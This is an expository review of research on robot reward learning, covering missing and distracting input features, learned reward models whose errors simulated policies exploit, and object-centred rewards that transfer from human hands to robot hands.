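A wrong weight can go unnoticed while its feature hardly varies. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* fixed the weights of the three features about which the data carried the least information. All three were set to 1, although the true values were 8, 3 and 8, and the score of −129.9 was almost unaffected. The same weights could cause serious errors in a setting where these features vary more.

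### What a missing feature costs

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define a measure of the damage from missing features, which they call the teaching risk. Let w be the list of true reward weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Let A be the matrix that converts the full list of features into those the learner receives. The teaching risk is

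ρ = the largest value of w · v, among all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

Here v is a feature change that the learner cannot detect, so ρ is the most the true reward can change per unit of such change. If A is a mask, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared true weights on the deleted features.

For example, let the true reward for carrying a cup be 0.8 × (distance from the laptop) + 0.6 × (how upright the cup is). Deleting uprightness gives a teaching risk of 0.6, and deleting the distance gives 0.8. Deleting the elbow angle gives 0, because its true weight is 0.

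Now suppose the learner matches the expert's average totals on the features it receives, to within ε. Haug and colleagues prove that

loss of true reward < ε/σ + ρ × D

D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. σ measures how much A shrinks the differences the learner can detect, and is 1 for a mask. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't affect ρ × D.

In the cup example, let both feature totals range from 0 to 1. D is then at most √2, or about 1.41, so deleting uprightness gives a bound of about 0.85 even if the learner exactly matches the expert's distance from the laptop. The actual loss in that case is at most 0.6, which occurs when the expert keeps the cup upright and the robot carries it upside down.

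A missing feature does less damage if the remaining features can stand in for it. If some weighted sum of the available features is within e of the true reward in every situation, the error adds at most 2e per step to the average loss, according to Syed and Schapire's theorem. In the earlier example of a power cable next to a laptop, a reward for avoiding the laptop also protects the cable until someone moves the laptop.

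Haug and colleagues also give an example in which a robot can learn poor behavior from a perfect expert. The robot moves left or right along five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and its only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. The expert goes to the right end and alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average reward of 0.75. A robot that alternates between the two leftmost cells has the same long-run average for the middle-cell feature, but its average reward is −0.75.

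If the expert instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the robot's worst match alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left. The expert's average reward falls to 0.25, but the robot's worst case improves to −0.25. The teaching risk is 1, its maximum, in both cases because the reward doesn't depend on the one feature the robot receives.

In larger grids with 100 features, performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Performance was often high even when the risk was fairly large, so the bound is pessimistic. Haug and colleagues also tried teaching the learner one new feature at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the risk most. With a mask, this is the deleted feature with the largest true weight. The method worked better than choosing at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature. However,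 calculating the teaching risk requires the true weights, which a designer usually doesn't know.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

Demonstrations can show that a feature is missing. Haug and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the behaviour that is best under the true reward looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. For example, a person who takes a detour around an object that isn't on the robot's feature list appears to be wasting time.

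Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this sign to detect missing features. They add a number β to the maximum-entropy formula for how closely the person appears to follow the reward:

P(τ) = exp(β × R(τ)) / Z

If β is 0, every trajectory is equally likely, and if β is large, the person almost always picks the best one. The robot estimates β together with the reward weights. The weight vector must have a fixed length, because doubling all the weights would have the same effect as doubling β. If the estimated β is low for every possible set of weights, none of the listed features explains what the person did.

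They tested this on a Jaco arm with three known features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. Twelve participants guided the arm as it carried a cup. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the known features, confidence was low for all weights, as intended.

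Two further tests showed how the method can fail. In one, the robot started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot assigned high confidence to the laptop as the reason for those paths. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and distance from the table was a known feature. They lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so the known features seemed to explain single demonstrations poorly even though none was missing. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations, it identified the right feature.

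For a push during the robot's movement, Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate, based on the comparison of pushes that FERL later adopted:

β = n / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push with the same effect on the known features. The number n is 7 for this arm, and λ is the weight on the person's effort. With λ = 1 and |u|² = 10, β is 3.5 if |u*|² is 9 and 0.39 if |u*|² is 1. In the second case, most of the person's effort did not change the known features.

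The robot then changes its weights less when its existing features explain the push poorly. In a study with 12 people, this significantly reduced errors when participants corrected a feature missing from the robot's reward function, and made no significant difference when the feature was already included. The robot doesn't learn the missing feature this way, but it avoids attributing the correction to another feature.

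Bobu and colleagues warn that the more rewards a robot can represent, the more easily it can explain a person's input with the wrong one. Surplus inputs can therefore hide missing ones. If the list includes every joint angle, some combination of angles will probably fit almost any detour, and β will stay high. The robot would need more varied demonstrations to rule out every wrong explanation.

The targeted questions in Merker and colleagues' work and in *Asking Smarter Questions* don't solve this problem, because they can only cover features from a given list of candidates.

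*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information is missing without needing a list of candidate inputs. In its example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but nobody recorded blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may produce a reward function under which B is better and the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The alternative explanation is that the doctors responded to something missing from the data.

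Their method first learns an ordinary reward and then freezes it. Next, it looks for the smallest adjustments to the reward, made separately for each trajectory, that make the expert's actions look nearly optimal. The size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing. The researchers tested the method by hiding inputs in a cancer simulator and in real intensive-care records:

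| Data | Inputs provided | Expert actions predicted by the ordinary reward | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | All except one weak predictor | 93.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded inputs | 63.2% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 13.66 |

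The adjustments grew as the researchers hid more useful inputs. Adding weak predictors to the intensive-care data hardly changed the size of the adjustments, so in this case the surplus inputs did not mask the missing ones. The adjustments can also show where information is missing. In a navigation task, they clustered around the place where the expert turned left or right for a reason absent from the data.

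In robot manipulation, a similar sign of missing information would be a person moving past a laptop sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right in the same recorded situation. But Benac and colleagues' method assumes that the expert acts nearly optimally, so it would also count careless movements as signs of missing information. They did not test it on robots, and they expect it to need much more data when the state has many variables.

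## What happens when inputs are added or removed in experiments

Worst-case bounds poorly predict how a neural network will behave with a given list of inputs. To study this experimentally, Tien and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons, had simulated robots maximise the learned rewards, and added or removed inputs to see what changed. Their work first appeared in 2022 and was published in 2023. Their networks were tiny by current standards, and more recent experiments use camera images, human labels and models with billions of weights.

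### Accurate reward models that trained bad policies

In Reacher, the simplest of the three main tasks, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon with pieces of food to a person's mouth. In the scratching task, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a hand-written true reward, which was used to label the data and measure the outcome, but the learner had no access to it.

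Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded attempts of very different quality by having this policy take random actions none, some or all of the time. For each of the 52,326 possible pairs among 324 attempts, a program picked the attempt with the higher true reward. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, then trained a new policy on the network's reward for a million steps.

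Held-out accuracy in the table is the share of 1,770 comparisons between new attempts that the reward model predicted correctly:

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Weak reinforcement learning could also cause low success rates, so the researchers used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher, although the other policy was better. In feeding, the totals were 277 and 124. Training had maximised the learned reward, so the problem was the reward itself.

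The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and the scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. More data greatly improved success only in feeding, from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, and in scratching it stayed near zero.

The HalfCheetah task, in which a robot learns to run, is an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the learned reward was roughly right once there were 7,140 comparisons.

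### Removing the irrelevant inputs

The Reacher reward model receives 13 numbers, of which five are relevant. Three give the displacement between fingertip and target, and two give the joint torques, which matter because the true reward penalises effort. The other eight describe the joint angles, the joint velocities and the target's position.

Removing all eight distractors greatly improved the trained policy. When only some were removed, performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. This is probably the most direct evidence for hiding the arm's joints from reward models learned from comparisons.

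To explain the spinning, Tien and colleagues measured how the learned reward changed with each input. The reward rose slightly with joint velocity, because fast movement happened to go with slightly higher rewards in the training data. Optimisation can make a small error like this large. Suppose the model adds 0.01 per unit of speed, and speeds in the data differ by at most 10. Speed then changes the reward by at most 0.1 per step, so it decides few comparisons. But if reaching the target is worth 0.5 per step, an arm that ignores the target and spins at a speed of 200 receives 2 per step, four times as much.

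In the feeding task, removing the 21 irrelevant inputs did not help, because the main error was in how the model used a relevant one. If y is the spoon's position in centimetres along a line from the front of the face to the back of the head, with the mouth at 0, the intended reward for being close is −|y|. In most recorded attempts the spoon approaches from the front, where y is negative and −|y| equals y, so a model that rewards y itself ranks these attempts correctly. But when the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the learned reward is +10 instead of the intended −10.

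The displacement from spoon to mouth is the kind of object-centric feature that designers tend to pick, so a good list of inputs doesn't guarantee a good reward. Masking inputs can't fix this error without removing something the reward needs. Using a plain distance instead of the signed displacement might fix it, and so might adding attempts in which the spoon goes behind the head. In a simulated lunar lander task, the learned reward also trained a very poor policy, even though only one of its nine inputs was irrelevant.

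### Adding random numbers

*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024) instead added inputs that were pure noise to simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, with a program as the teacher. In one test, noise raised the number of inputs for a running robot from 17, all useful, to 171. With 1,000 comparisons, performance fell as the share of noise inputs grew towards 95%.

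Fresh random numbers have no lasting connection to the labels, so this experiment mostly measures how much harder it is to find the useful inputs among many others. Performance was even worse when the added inputs had a similar range of values to the real ones.

R2N, a method for handling noise inputs, learns during training which inputs to use. The first layer of the reward model starts with only a fifth of its possible connections to the inputs. After every 100 updates, R2N cuts the weakest fifth of these connections and adds the same number of new ones where a change would reduce the training error fastest. It does the same in the policy and the value function. Adding R2N improved the final result in all 15 combinations of three learning algorithms and five tasks, each with 70% or 90% noise inputs.

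On the running robot, filtering the inputs of only the reward model, or of only the policy and value function, worked significantly worse than filtering the inputs of all three. Filtering the reward model's inputs is therefore not enough when the policy receives the same irrelevant inputs. An L1 penalty, which Ng's theory favours for linear rewards, led to slower learning than R2N in four of the five tasks, but the researchers applied it only to the reward model.

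### Hiding the food and adding a "scratched" input

Tien and colleagues also removed information that the reward depends on. When they hid the food from the reward model, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food because the reward model could not penalise spilling.

The 97% is hard to reconcile with the 60% in the main experiment, where the reward model also had all the relevant inputs. The paper does not explain the difference, but 4% is far below both.

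A policy trained on the true reward without sensing the food still succeeded in 99% of attempts, so the robot could feed someone without this information as long as its reward depended on the food. The usual argument for hiding the arm from the reward model concerns the opposite case, in which the policy needs an input that the reward model does better without.

In the scratching task, success was low even though the reward model's raw inputs contained all the information needed to compute the true reward. That reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the previous contact and doesn't press too hard. Success stayed low with more comparisons, with larger networks and without distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicates whether the robot has just scratched successfully.

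They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout an attempt more easily than a rule that combines many inputs, each relevant only at certain moments. This supports computing features by hand, but only up to a point. An input that marks a successful scratch is already close to the reward itself, so if a designer could measure it on a real robot, the network would have little left to learn.

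### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

As in the earlier example of the coloured cubes, held-out comparisons share the accidental patterns of the training data. For example, if the spoon rarely goes behind the head in the training data, it rarely does in the held-out comparisons either. But a policy that maximises the reward isn't constrained to the situations covered by the data.

Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that is 0 when they are equivalent. They calculated it once on situations like those in the training data and once on situations that arose while a policy trained on the learned reward. Each pair of rows below is a separate comparison:

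| Reward model | Distance from the true reward, training data | Distance from the true reward, policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the states the policy visited. Labelling errors had the same effect. Only the problem caused by the missing food information was already obvious in the training data. Calculating this distance requires the true reward, so someone training a real robot could not use it as a check.

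Larger networks steadily improved the trained policy only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

Two possible remedies also failed. Penalising the policy for moving away from the training data made its behaviour worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier that calculated the penalty. The policies also remained poor when comparisons were collected on their own attempts, with ten new attempts per round for 50 rounds, even though one would expect these comparisons to expose the unwanted behaviour. The researchers call this second test preliminary.

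Chance can also affect what a reward model learns. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses a grid world in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves. In attempts that go straight to the goal, the water becomes calm only there, so calm water predicts success. The reward model learned to reward the wrong thing in some training runs but not in others. A method that chose more informative comparisons reduced the number of bad runs, but the statistical evidence was weak.

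An average over many comparisons can also hide a serious error in a few of them. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, Robometer scored a success above a failure 85% of the time. This figure is a weighted average:

overall score = λ × (score against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (score against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, which was 17% before training. Robometer scored 54% against those failures, barely above chance, and about 91% against the others, which gives an overall score of roughly 85% (0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91%). The overall score mostly reflects failures in which the robot achieved little, which are easy to recognise.

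### Images, human labels and larger models

A vision-language model encodes far more information about mouths, spoons and cups than the small networks of Tien and colleagues, which might prevent such mistakes. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three recent reward models with people's ratings of real robot videos. When the robot picked up and placed objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. When it used tools, they matched people on 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would match 50%.

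In one video, a robot pours nuts onto a plate and spills some beside it. The scores from two of the models kept rising as the nuts fell. Unlike in the hidden-food experiment, the image contained the relevant information, but the scores didn't reflect it. Tian and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, so their results don't show how the errors would affect a robot's behavior.

Luo and colleagues did train policies, using a simulated task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube had started lower in the camera view, so starting position was a distractor. Before training, the researchers predicted that the policy would come to favour the wrong cube only when that cube started in the lower position. In that arrangement, stacks with the wrong cube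 rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the cubes swapped places, they fell from 18% to zero.

They turned this into a check to run before training. Someone labels 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run, and the reward model scores them. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, although two of the checks were made after the fact. It only covers failures that someone has thought to define, and few designers would have listed "spins very fast" in advance.

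Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) provide the broadest evidence from a real robot in *The Right Kind of Wrong*. They adapted Robometer with small sets of failed attempts from four sources, then used the original and adapted versions to train a Franka arm on three tasks. To compare accuracy on videos with success on the robot, they also had people score 250 separate robot videos.

Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the robot's success correlated at 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked the videos and at 0.24 with how well it detected successes. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The accuracy scores did show that one reward was badly broken, the original Robometer on cup stacking. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and in one example the model estimated about 50% progress before any cup had moved. Training with this reward cut the robot's success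 rate from 45% to 5%, even though the reward also included a person's judgment of whether each attempt succeeded.

Adding failure examples raised the average success rate over the three tasks from 40% with the original Robometer to between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Ten recorded policy attempts per task improved the accuracy scores, but twenty made them worse than with no adaptation. Training also lasted longer with more data, so it is unclear whether the extra attempts or the longer training lowered the scores.

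Lee and colleagues found a much closer connection between accuracy and behaviour. On three simulated tasks, their reward models' accuracy on held-out attempts correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the trained policies. They compared the untuned original model with versions from different stages of training, so some were probably much worse than others. Accuracy may be useful for separating bad reward models from decent ones but not for choosing among the decent ones, which would fit both results. Both groups also used DSRL, which only steers a pretrained policy and so limits how strange its behaviour can become, whereas Tien and colleagues trained their policies from scratch.

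Accuracy is more informative when the test conditions differ from those in training. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, accuracy on a simulated task absent from training correlated at 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies. That comparison involved only four training methods, and the policies learned from recorded attempts, which gave them less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. Swapping the colours of the cubes is another such test, but the designer must already suspect that the reward depends on colour.

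### How to test whether scale solves the problem

Some large models still fail, so scale has not removed the problem so far, but these failures don't show whether the problem shrinks as models grow. RoboReward has twice as many parameters as Robometer and led to the same wrong-drawer failures, but the two models also differ in training data and objectives. Tien and colleagues varied size alone, but only among networks far too small to encode any knowledge of drawers or mouths.

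A decisive experiment would vary model size and inputs together. It would take several sizes of one pretrained model and fine-tune them on the same human comparisons, using three versions of each video:

- the full image
- the image with the arm and irrelevant objects edited out
- the image with something relevant hidden, such as the food

The training data should include one distractor feature that always agrees with the preferred choice and another that agrees 95% of the time. A model could learn to ignore the first only with prior knowledge. The experiment would then train policies on each learned reward in a simulator that records what really happened, with several runs per reward, each long enough to reveal errors that a policy can exploit.

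The main result is the difference in true success between policies trained with the full images and those trained with the edited images. If this difference shrinks towards zero as the models grow, and stays there with longer training, scale removes the need to hide irrelevant inputs. If held-out accuracy rises but the difference remains, someone still has to choose the inputs. Hiding the food should reduce true success at every model size.

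Luo and colleagues ran a small part of this experiment by putting the irrelevant objects back before scoring. These distractors still affected their 4-billion-parameter model, but no published study seems to have repeated the comparison across model sizes.

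## Whether hiding the hand lets a reward carry over to other bodies

A short list of inputs can limit a reward to one task, but it may also let the reward work for different bodies. Suppose a person slides a box 20 cm to the right and a robot does the same. The person's hand has five soft fingers, while the robot's may have four hard ones or only two. A reward that depends on finger positions needs a rule for translating one hand into the other, whereas one that depends only on the path of the box gives both attempts the same score. Merel and colleagues' three-link arm learned from a two-link arm's demonstrations for the same reason.

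If hiding the hand lets a reward carry over from human hands, a robot could learn from ordinary videos of people, which are much easier to record than demonstrations with a remotely controlled robot hand. Only the reward would carry over, so each robot would still have to train its own policy on it.

### Scoring a robot hand by the object's motion

Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, taught a four-fingered Allegro hand from one video of a person doing each task. Their method, HuDOR, doesn't train a reward model. It computes the reward from tracked objects:

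1. A pretrained network finds the object in the first frame from a short description, such as "green music box".
2. Another network follows points on the object through the person's video and the robot's.
3. For each video, the software averages how far the points have moved since the first frame.
4. The reward at each moment is minus the distance between the two averages.

If the object has moved 40 pixels to the right in the person's video and 25 in the robot's, the reward is −15. For the music box, whose lid turns as it opens, the reward also compares rotation.

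The robot starts by replaying the person's fingertip movements and learns to correct them, so the method still uses the human hand outside the reward. After at most an hour of practice per task, the robot picked up a piece of bread in 8 of 10 trials, slid and picked up a thin card in 7, and opened the music box in 6. Policies that only copied 30 human demonstrations succeeded in 3, 0 and 0 trials, a difference that mostly shows the value of practice.

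Guzey and colleagues tested the reward itself by replacing it with one that compared whole images. The replacement worked about as well for sliding a sheet of paper, which filled much of the view, but failed for the music box, where the camera had to be closer and the robot's hand looked too different from the person's. It processed the images with a small network pretrained on ordinary photographs, so its failure is weak evidence about current reward models.

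Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, also compute their reward, but they train in a simulator. They scan the object and the table, track the object's position and rotation in one human video, and use

reward = exp(−α × d)

Here d is the sum of the distances between three points fixed to the object and their positions at the same moment in the video, and α sets how quickly the reward falls as d grows. Using three points makes the reward depend on rotation as well as position. The trained policies ran on a real arm with an Allegro hand. Over seven tasks with ten trials each, they did 55% better than a replay of the person's movements shifted to match the object's starting position.

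The object's path can also show part of the person's strategy. In one task, a plate lies flat on the table and is too large to grasp directly. The person tilts it up against a wall, lifts it and puts it in a dish rack. In simulation, the robot learned to do the same from a reward based on the full path. With a reward based only on the final position, it tried to lift the plate straight away and got stuck.

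The robot used its fingers differently from the person, however. The person raised the plate with the ring and little fingers. The much larger Allegro hand tilted the plate with its ring finger, then clamped it between its index and middle fingers.

Lum and colleagues tested a reward that also scores how closely the robot's fingertips follow the person's. In three training runs on the plate task, this slowed learning and brought no substantial improvement by the end. They still needed the person's hand pose to set the start of each training attempt, when the robot's hand is posed like the person's just before the object moves. Other starting poses led to much lower rewards.

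Two other methods from 2025 compute rewards from object motion:

- Dan, Kedia and Chao (2025), in *X-Sim*, report 30% more task progress on average than baselines, including ones that track the hand, over five tasks.
- *GenFlowRL* (2025) follows the flow of points on the object, and its tasks include folding. On a real arm, a reward from human demonstrations rose steadily during robot movements matched to them, but this test did not train a policy on the reward.

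### Learning a reward from whole images

A reward can also carry over with the hand in full view. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, learn a reward from videos of several different bodies doing the same task. A network φ turns each frame into a list of numbers. Training picks a frame in one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then looks for the closest match to that in the first. If it starts at frame 30 and returns to frame 34, the loss is (34 − 30)² = 16. The stages of the task are what the videos have in common, so the network can reduce this loss by describing progress and ignoring the body. The reward is then

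r = −|φ(current frame) − g|² / κ

where g is the average of φ over the last frames of the demonstrations, and κ is a scaling constant.

Zakka and colleagues tested transfer between bodies in a 2D simulation, where sticks of three lengths and a gripper had to push three blocks into a zone. They trained the reward on about 1,000 demonstrations from each of three bodies, then used it to train a policy for the fourth. They repeated this with each body as the unseen one. The long stick can sweep up all the blocks at once, while the gripper often takes them one at a time, so copying movements would not have been enough. Rewards from their method, XIRL, worked significantly better on unseen bodies than the other learned rewards tested.

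Varying the body during training can therefore make a reward carry over to other bodies, as hiding the hand can. General-purpose reward models trained on many robots also work fairly well on a new robot.

XIRL assumes that every demonstration succeeds. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, mixed in failed and partly successful attempts. The policy for an unseen stick then got no blocks close to the zone. They suspect that matching the videos' final frames made the end of a failed attempt look like success.

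A reward learned from 5,000 simulated preferences recovered much of the loss. Sorting the 600 training videos by quality and matching only videos of similar quality also recovered much of it. The sorted version ranked 71% of test pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the version that failed, so accuracy was again a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performed.

Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, kept XIRL's training method but changed its input. Their reward model, GraphIRL, is also learned, but it receives only boxes drawn around the objects and the distances between them. They trained both models on videos of people, trained policies in simulation, and ran them on a real xArm robot. The table shows success over 15 trials per task:

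| Task | XIRL, whole images | GraphIRL, boxes | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a goal | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Reach a marker with the gripper | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Put a peg in a box | 6% | 53% | 60% |

This result strongly supports restricting the inputs, but it doesn't test hiding the hand. The boxes also remove colours, textures and backgrounds, which differed greatly between the human videos and the simulator. The whole-image model was at a further disadvantage because its training videos showed no robots. GraphIRL also still receives the position of the hand or gripper, and success in the reaching task depends on that position. The restriction removes the hand's appearance, which suggests that a reward may need the hand's position as an input even when its shape doesn't matter.

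Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compute a reward of this kind. A "mask" in their work marks the pixels that belong to the target object, and both the policy and the reward use it. If the object fills a share p of the image, the main part of the reward is

2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

or 0.24 when the object fills 5% of the image and 0.76 when it fills 20%. The camera is mounted near the robot's hand, so the object looks larger as the hand approaches. The same formula suits any arm with such a camera, and the method reached a 99% success rate at reaching objects with Franka and UR10e arms. It would not work with an ordinary video of a person, because the size of the object in a fixed camera's view doesn't depend on where the hand is.

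### When the right object path is not enough

A reward that depends only on the object gives equal scores to two attempts that move the object in the same way. This makes transfer between hands possible, but the reward can't score one grip above another. *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that brings a hammer to the target position at a nail but can't use it because it is holding the hammer by the head.

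The clearest comparison comes from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HandMimicX*. From one human video, they take the pose of the hand when it first touches the object, including the shape of the fingers, the hand's position relative to the object and the parts of the hand in contact. They compute a reward that combines moving the object to its targets with matching this pose, and they also trained policies without the pose prior. The table gives success rates in simulation, where success means moving the object through five random targets in a row:

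| Task | Without the human hand pose | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Hang up an umbrella | 64.1% | 83.9% |
| Stand a spray bottle upright | 64.5% | 81.9% |
| Move a cup | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Hammer a nail | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| Lift a pepper | 75.9% | 87.8% |
| Sweep debris | 79.4% | 85.7% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Stack bowls | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Average | 75.1% | 85.4% |

The gains are notable because success depended only on the object. Matching the pose probably helped the robot find firmer grips much sooner. The eggplant and the bowls showed no gain, perhaps because they are easy to hold in many ways.

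This seems to contradict the plate experiment by Lum and colleagues, where scoring the fingertips didn't help. But their robot already started each attempt in the person's hand pose, so it had much of the same information without a reward for it. Their extra reward also followed the fingertips through the whole attempt, including moments when the robot's larger hand needed a different strategy. Gao and colleagues instead score the hand against a single pose relative to the object. The effect in the table also ranges from about −1 to +20 percentage points across tasks, so a single task can't show whether scoring the hand helps in general.

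Following a person's hand too closely has its own cost. Kuang and colleagues train one policy on two kinds of simulated attempts. In tracking attempts, a computed reward scores how closely the object, wrist, fingers and contacts follow a human recording. In the other attempts, the goals are moved away from the recording, and the reward covers only the object's arrival and the wrist. They compared this with each half alone and with SimToolReal, an earlier method that rewards object goals, on 12 objects:

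| Training | Recorded motions | Similar new motions | Random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimToolReal | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| Object and wrist goals only | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| Tracking only | 97% | 32% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 80% | 27% |

The first two columns show how much of a motion the robot completed before the object was more than 5 cm or 20 degrees off course. The last column shows how often it reached ten goals in a row. Tracking alone worked almost perfectly on the recorded motions but poorly elsewhere. The combination did far better on new motions, though SimToolReal completed all ten random goals slightly more often.

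These results don't isolate the effect of the finger terms. Leaving out the tracking attempts also removes the reward for keeping the object on its path at every step, which makes learning harder for a second reason. SimToolReal started from a model pretrained on long, thin tools, and many test objects had other shapes. None of the three measures tests whether the robot held a tool in a usable way, which Kuang and colleagues judge from images.

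### Triggers, contact and force

For some tasks, the hand's pose is the goal. A drill, for example, is useful only if the index finger can pull the trigger, and the drill itself need not move. In *Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping*, Pavlichenko and Behnke (2025) manually wrote a reward for such grasps and trained policies in simulation for drills, spray bottles and mugs. They described the target either by the hand's full pose relative to the object, including the finger joints, or by only the position of the index fingertip and the orientation of the hand.

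Policies learned to reach both kinds of target on unfamiliar objects from these categories. The shorter description is easier to provide for a new object and lets the robot choose where to put its other fingers, but it doesn't guarantee a grip secure enough for lifting. It would presumably also carry over better to other hands, because "index fingertip on the trigger" applies to any hand with an index finger, while a list of joint angles fits only one design. Pavlichenko and Behnke did not test this, since they used a single hand.

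Contact may be another useful input that different hands share. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), removing the contact reward made training unstable and lowered success at grasping five objects. Removing the reward for following the object's path made learning much slower. The researchers also replaced one of the robot's hands with a different model, repeated the training, and report consistent performance. *HERMES* (2025) also combines the object's path with the positions of the palm and fingertips relative to the object, and counts those positions only when there is enough contact.

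Force is harder to learn from people, because a video doesn't record it. A gentle grip on a paper cup and one just short of crushing it can move the cup along the same path. Gao and colleagues list the lack of contact forces as a limitation, since even their contact terms cover only which parts of the hand touch the object.

Similarly, an object-only reward doesn't change if the robot's elbow hits a shelf while the box stays on course. Showing the reward model the arm doesn't guarantee that it will penalize collisions. When a robot arm hit a drawer instead of opening it, XIRL gave the arm partial reward for moving towards the drawer. All of XIRL's demonstrations were successful, so it had no examples of what to avoid.

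Designers usually handle these cases with separate hand-written terms. *EgoAERO* (2026) penalises jerky, high-torque movement and ends an attempt if the simulated hand sinks too far into an object. Kuang and colleagues penalise high torques, exceeding joint limits and sinking into the table. Although these terms depend on the robot's state, they don't need a human example, so they don't make the rest of the reward harder to carry over to other bodies.

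### Which hand inputs to keep

To decide whether a reward should include the hand's state, a designer can imagine two attempts in which the object moves identically but the hand does something different. If both are equally good, as with sliding a box or racking a plate, the hand's state doesn't matter, and leaving it out lets more bodies use the reward. If one is worse because the finger can't reach the trigger or the grip crushes the cup, the reward needs the hand's state and fails on every body without it.

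In the second case, the reward seldom needs all of the hand's state. Fingertip positions relative to the object, and which parts of the hand touch it, have rough equivalents on many hands, but joint angles mostly don't. Torques and collisions matter too, but each robot can measure its own.

The evidence for this division is indirect. HuDOR and the method of Lum and colleagues leave the hand out of the reward, but they compute the reward from tracked objects instead of learning it. XIRL and GraphIRL learn their rewards, but both keep the hand in some form. No published study seems to have learned rewards from human videos with and without the hand's state, keeping everything else the same, and then used each reward to train several different robot hands.

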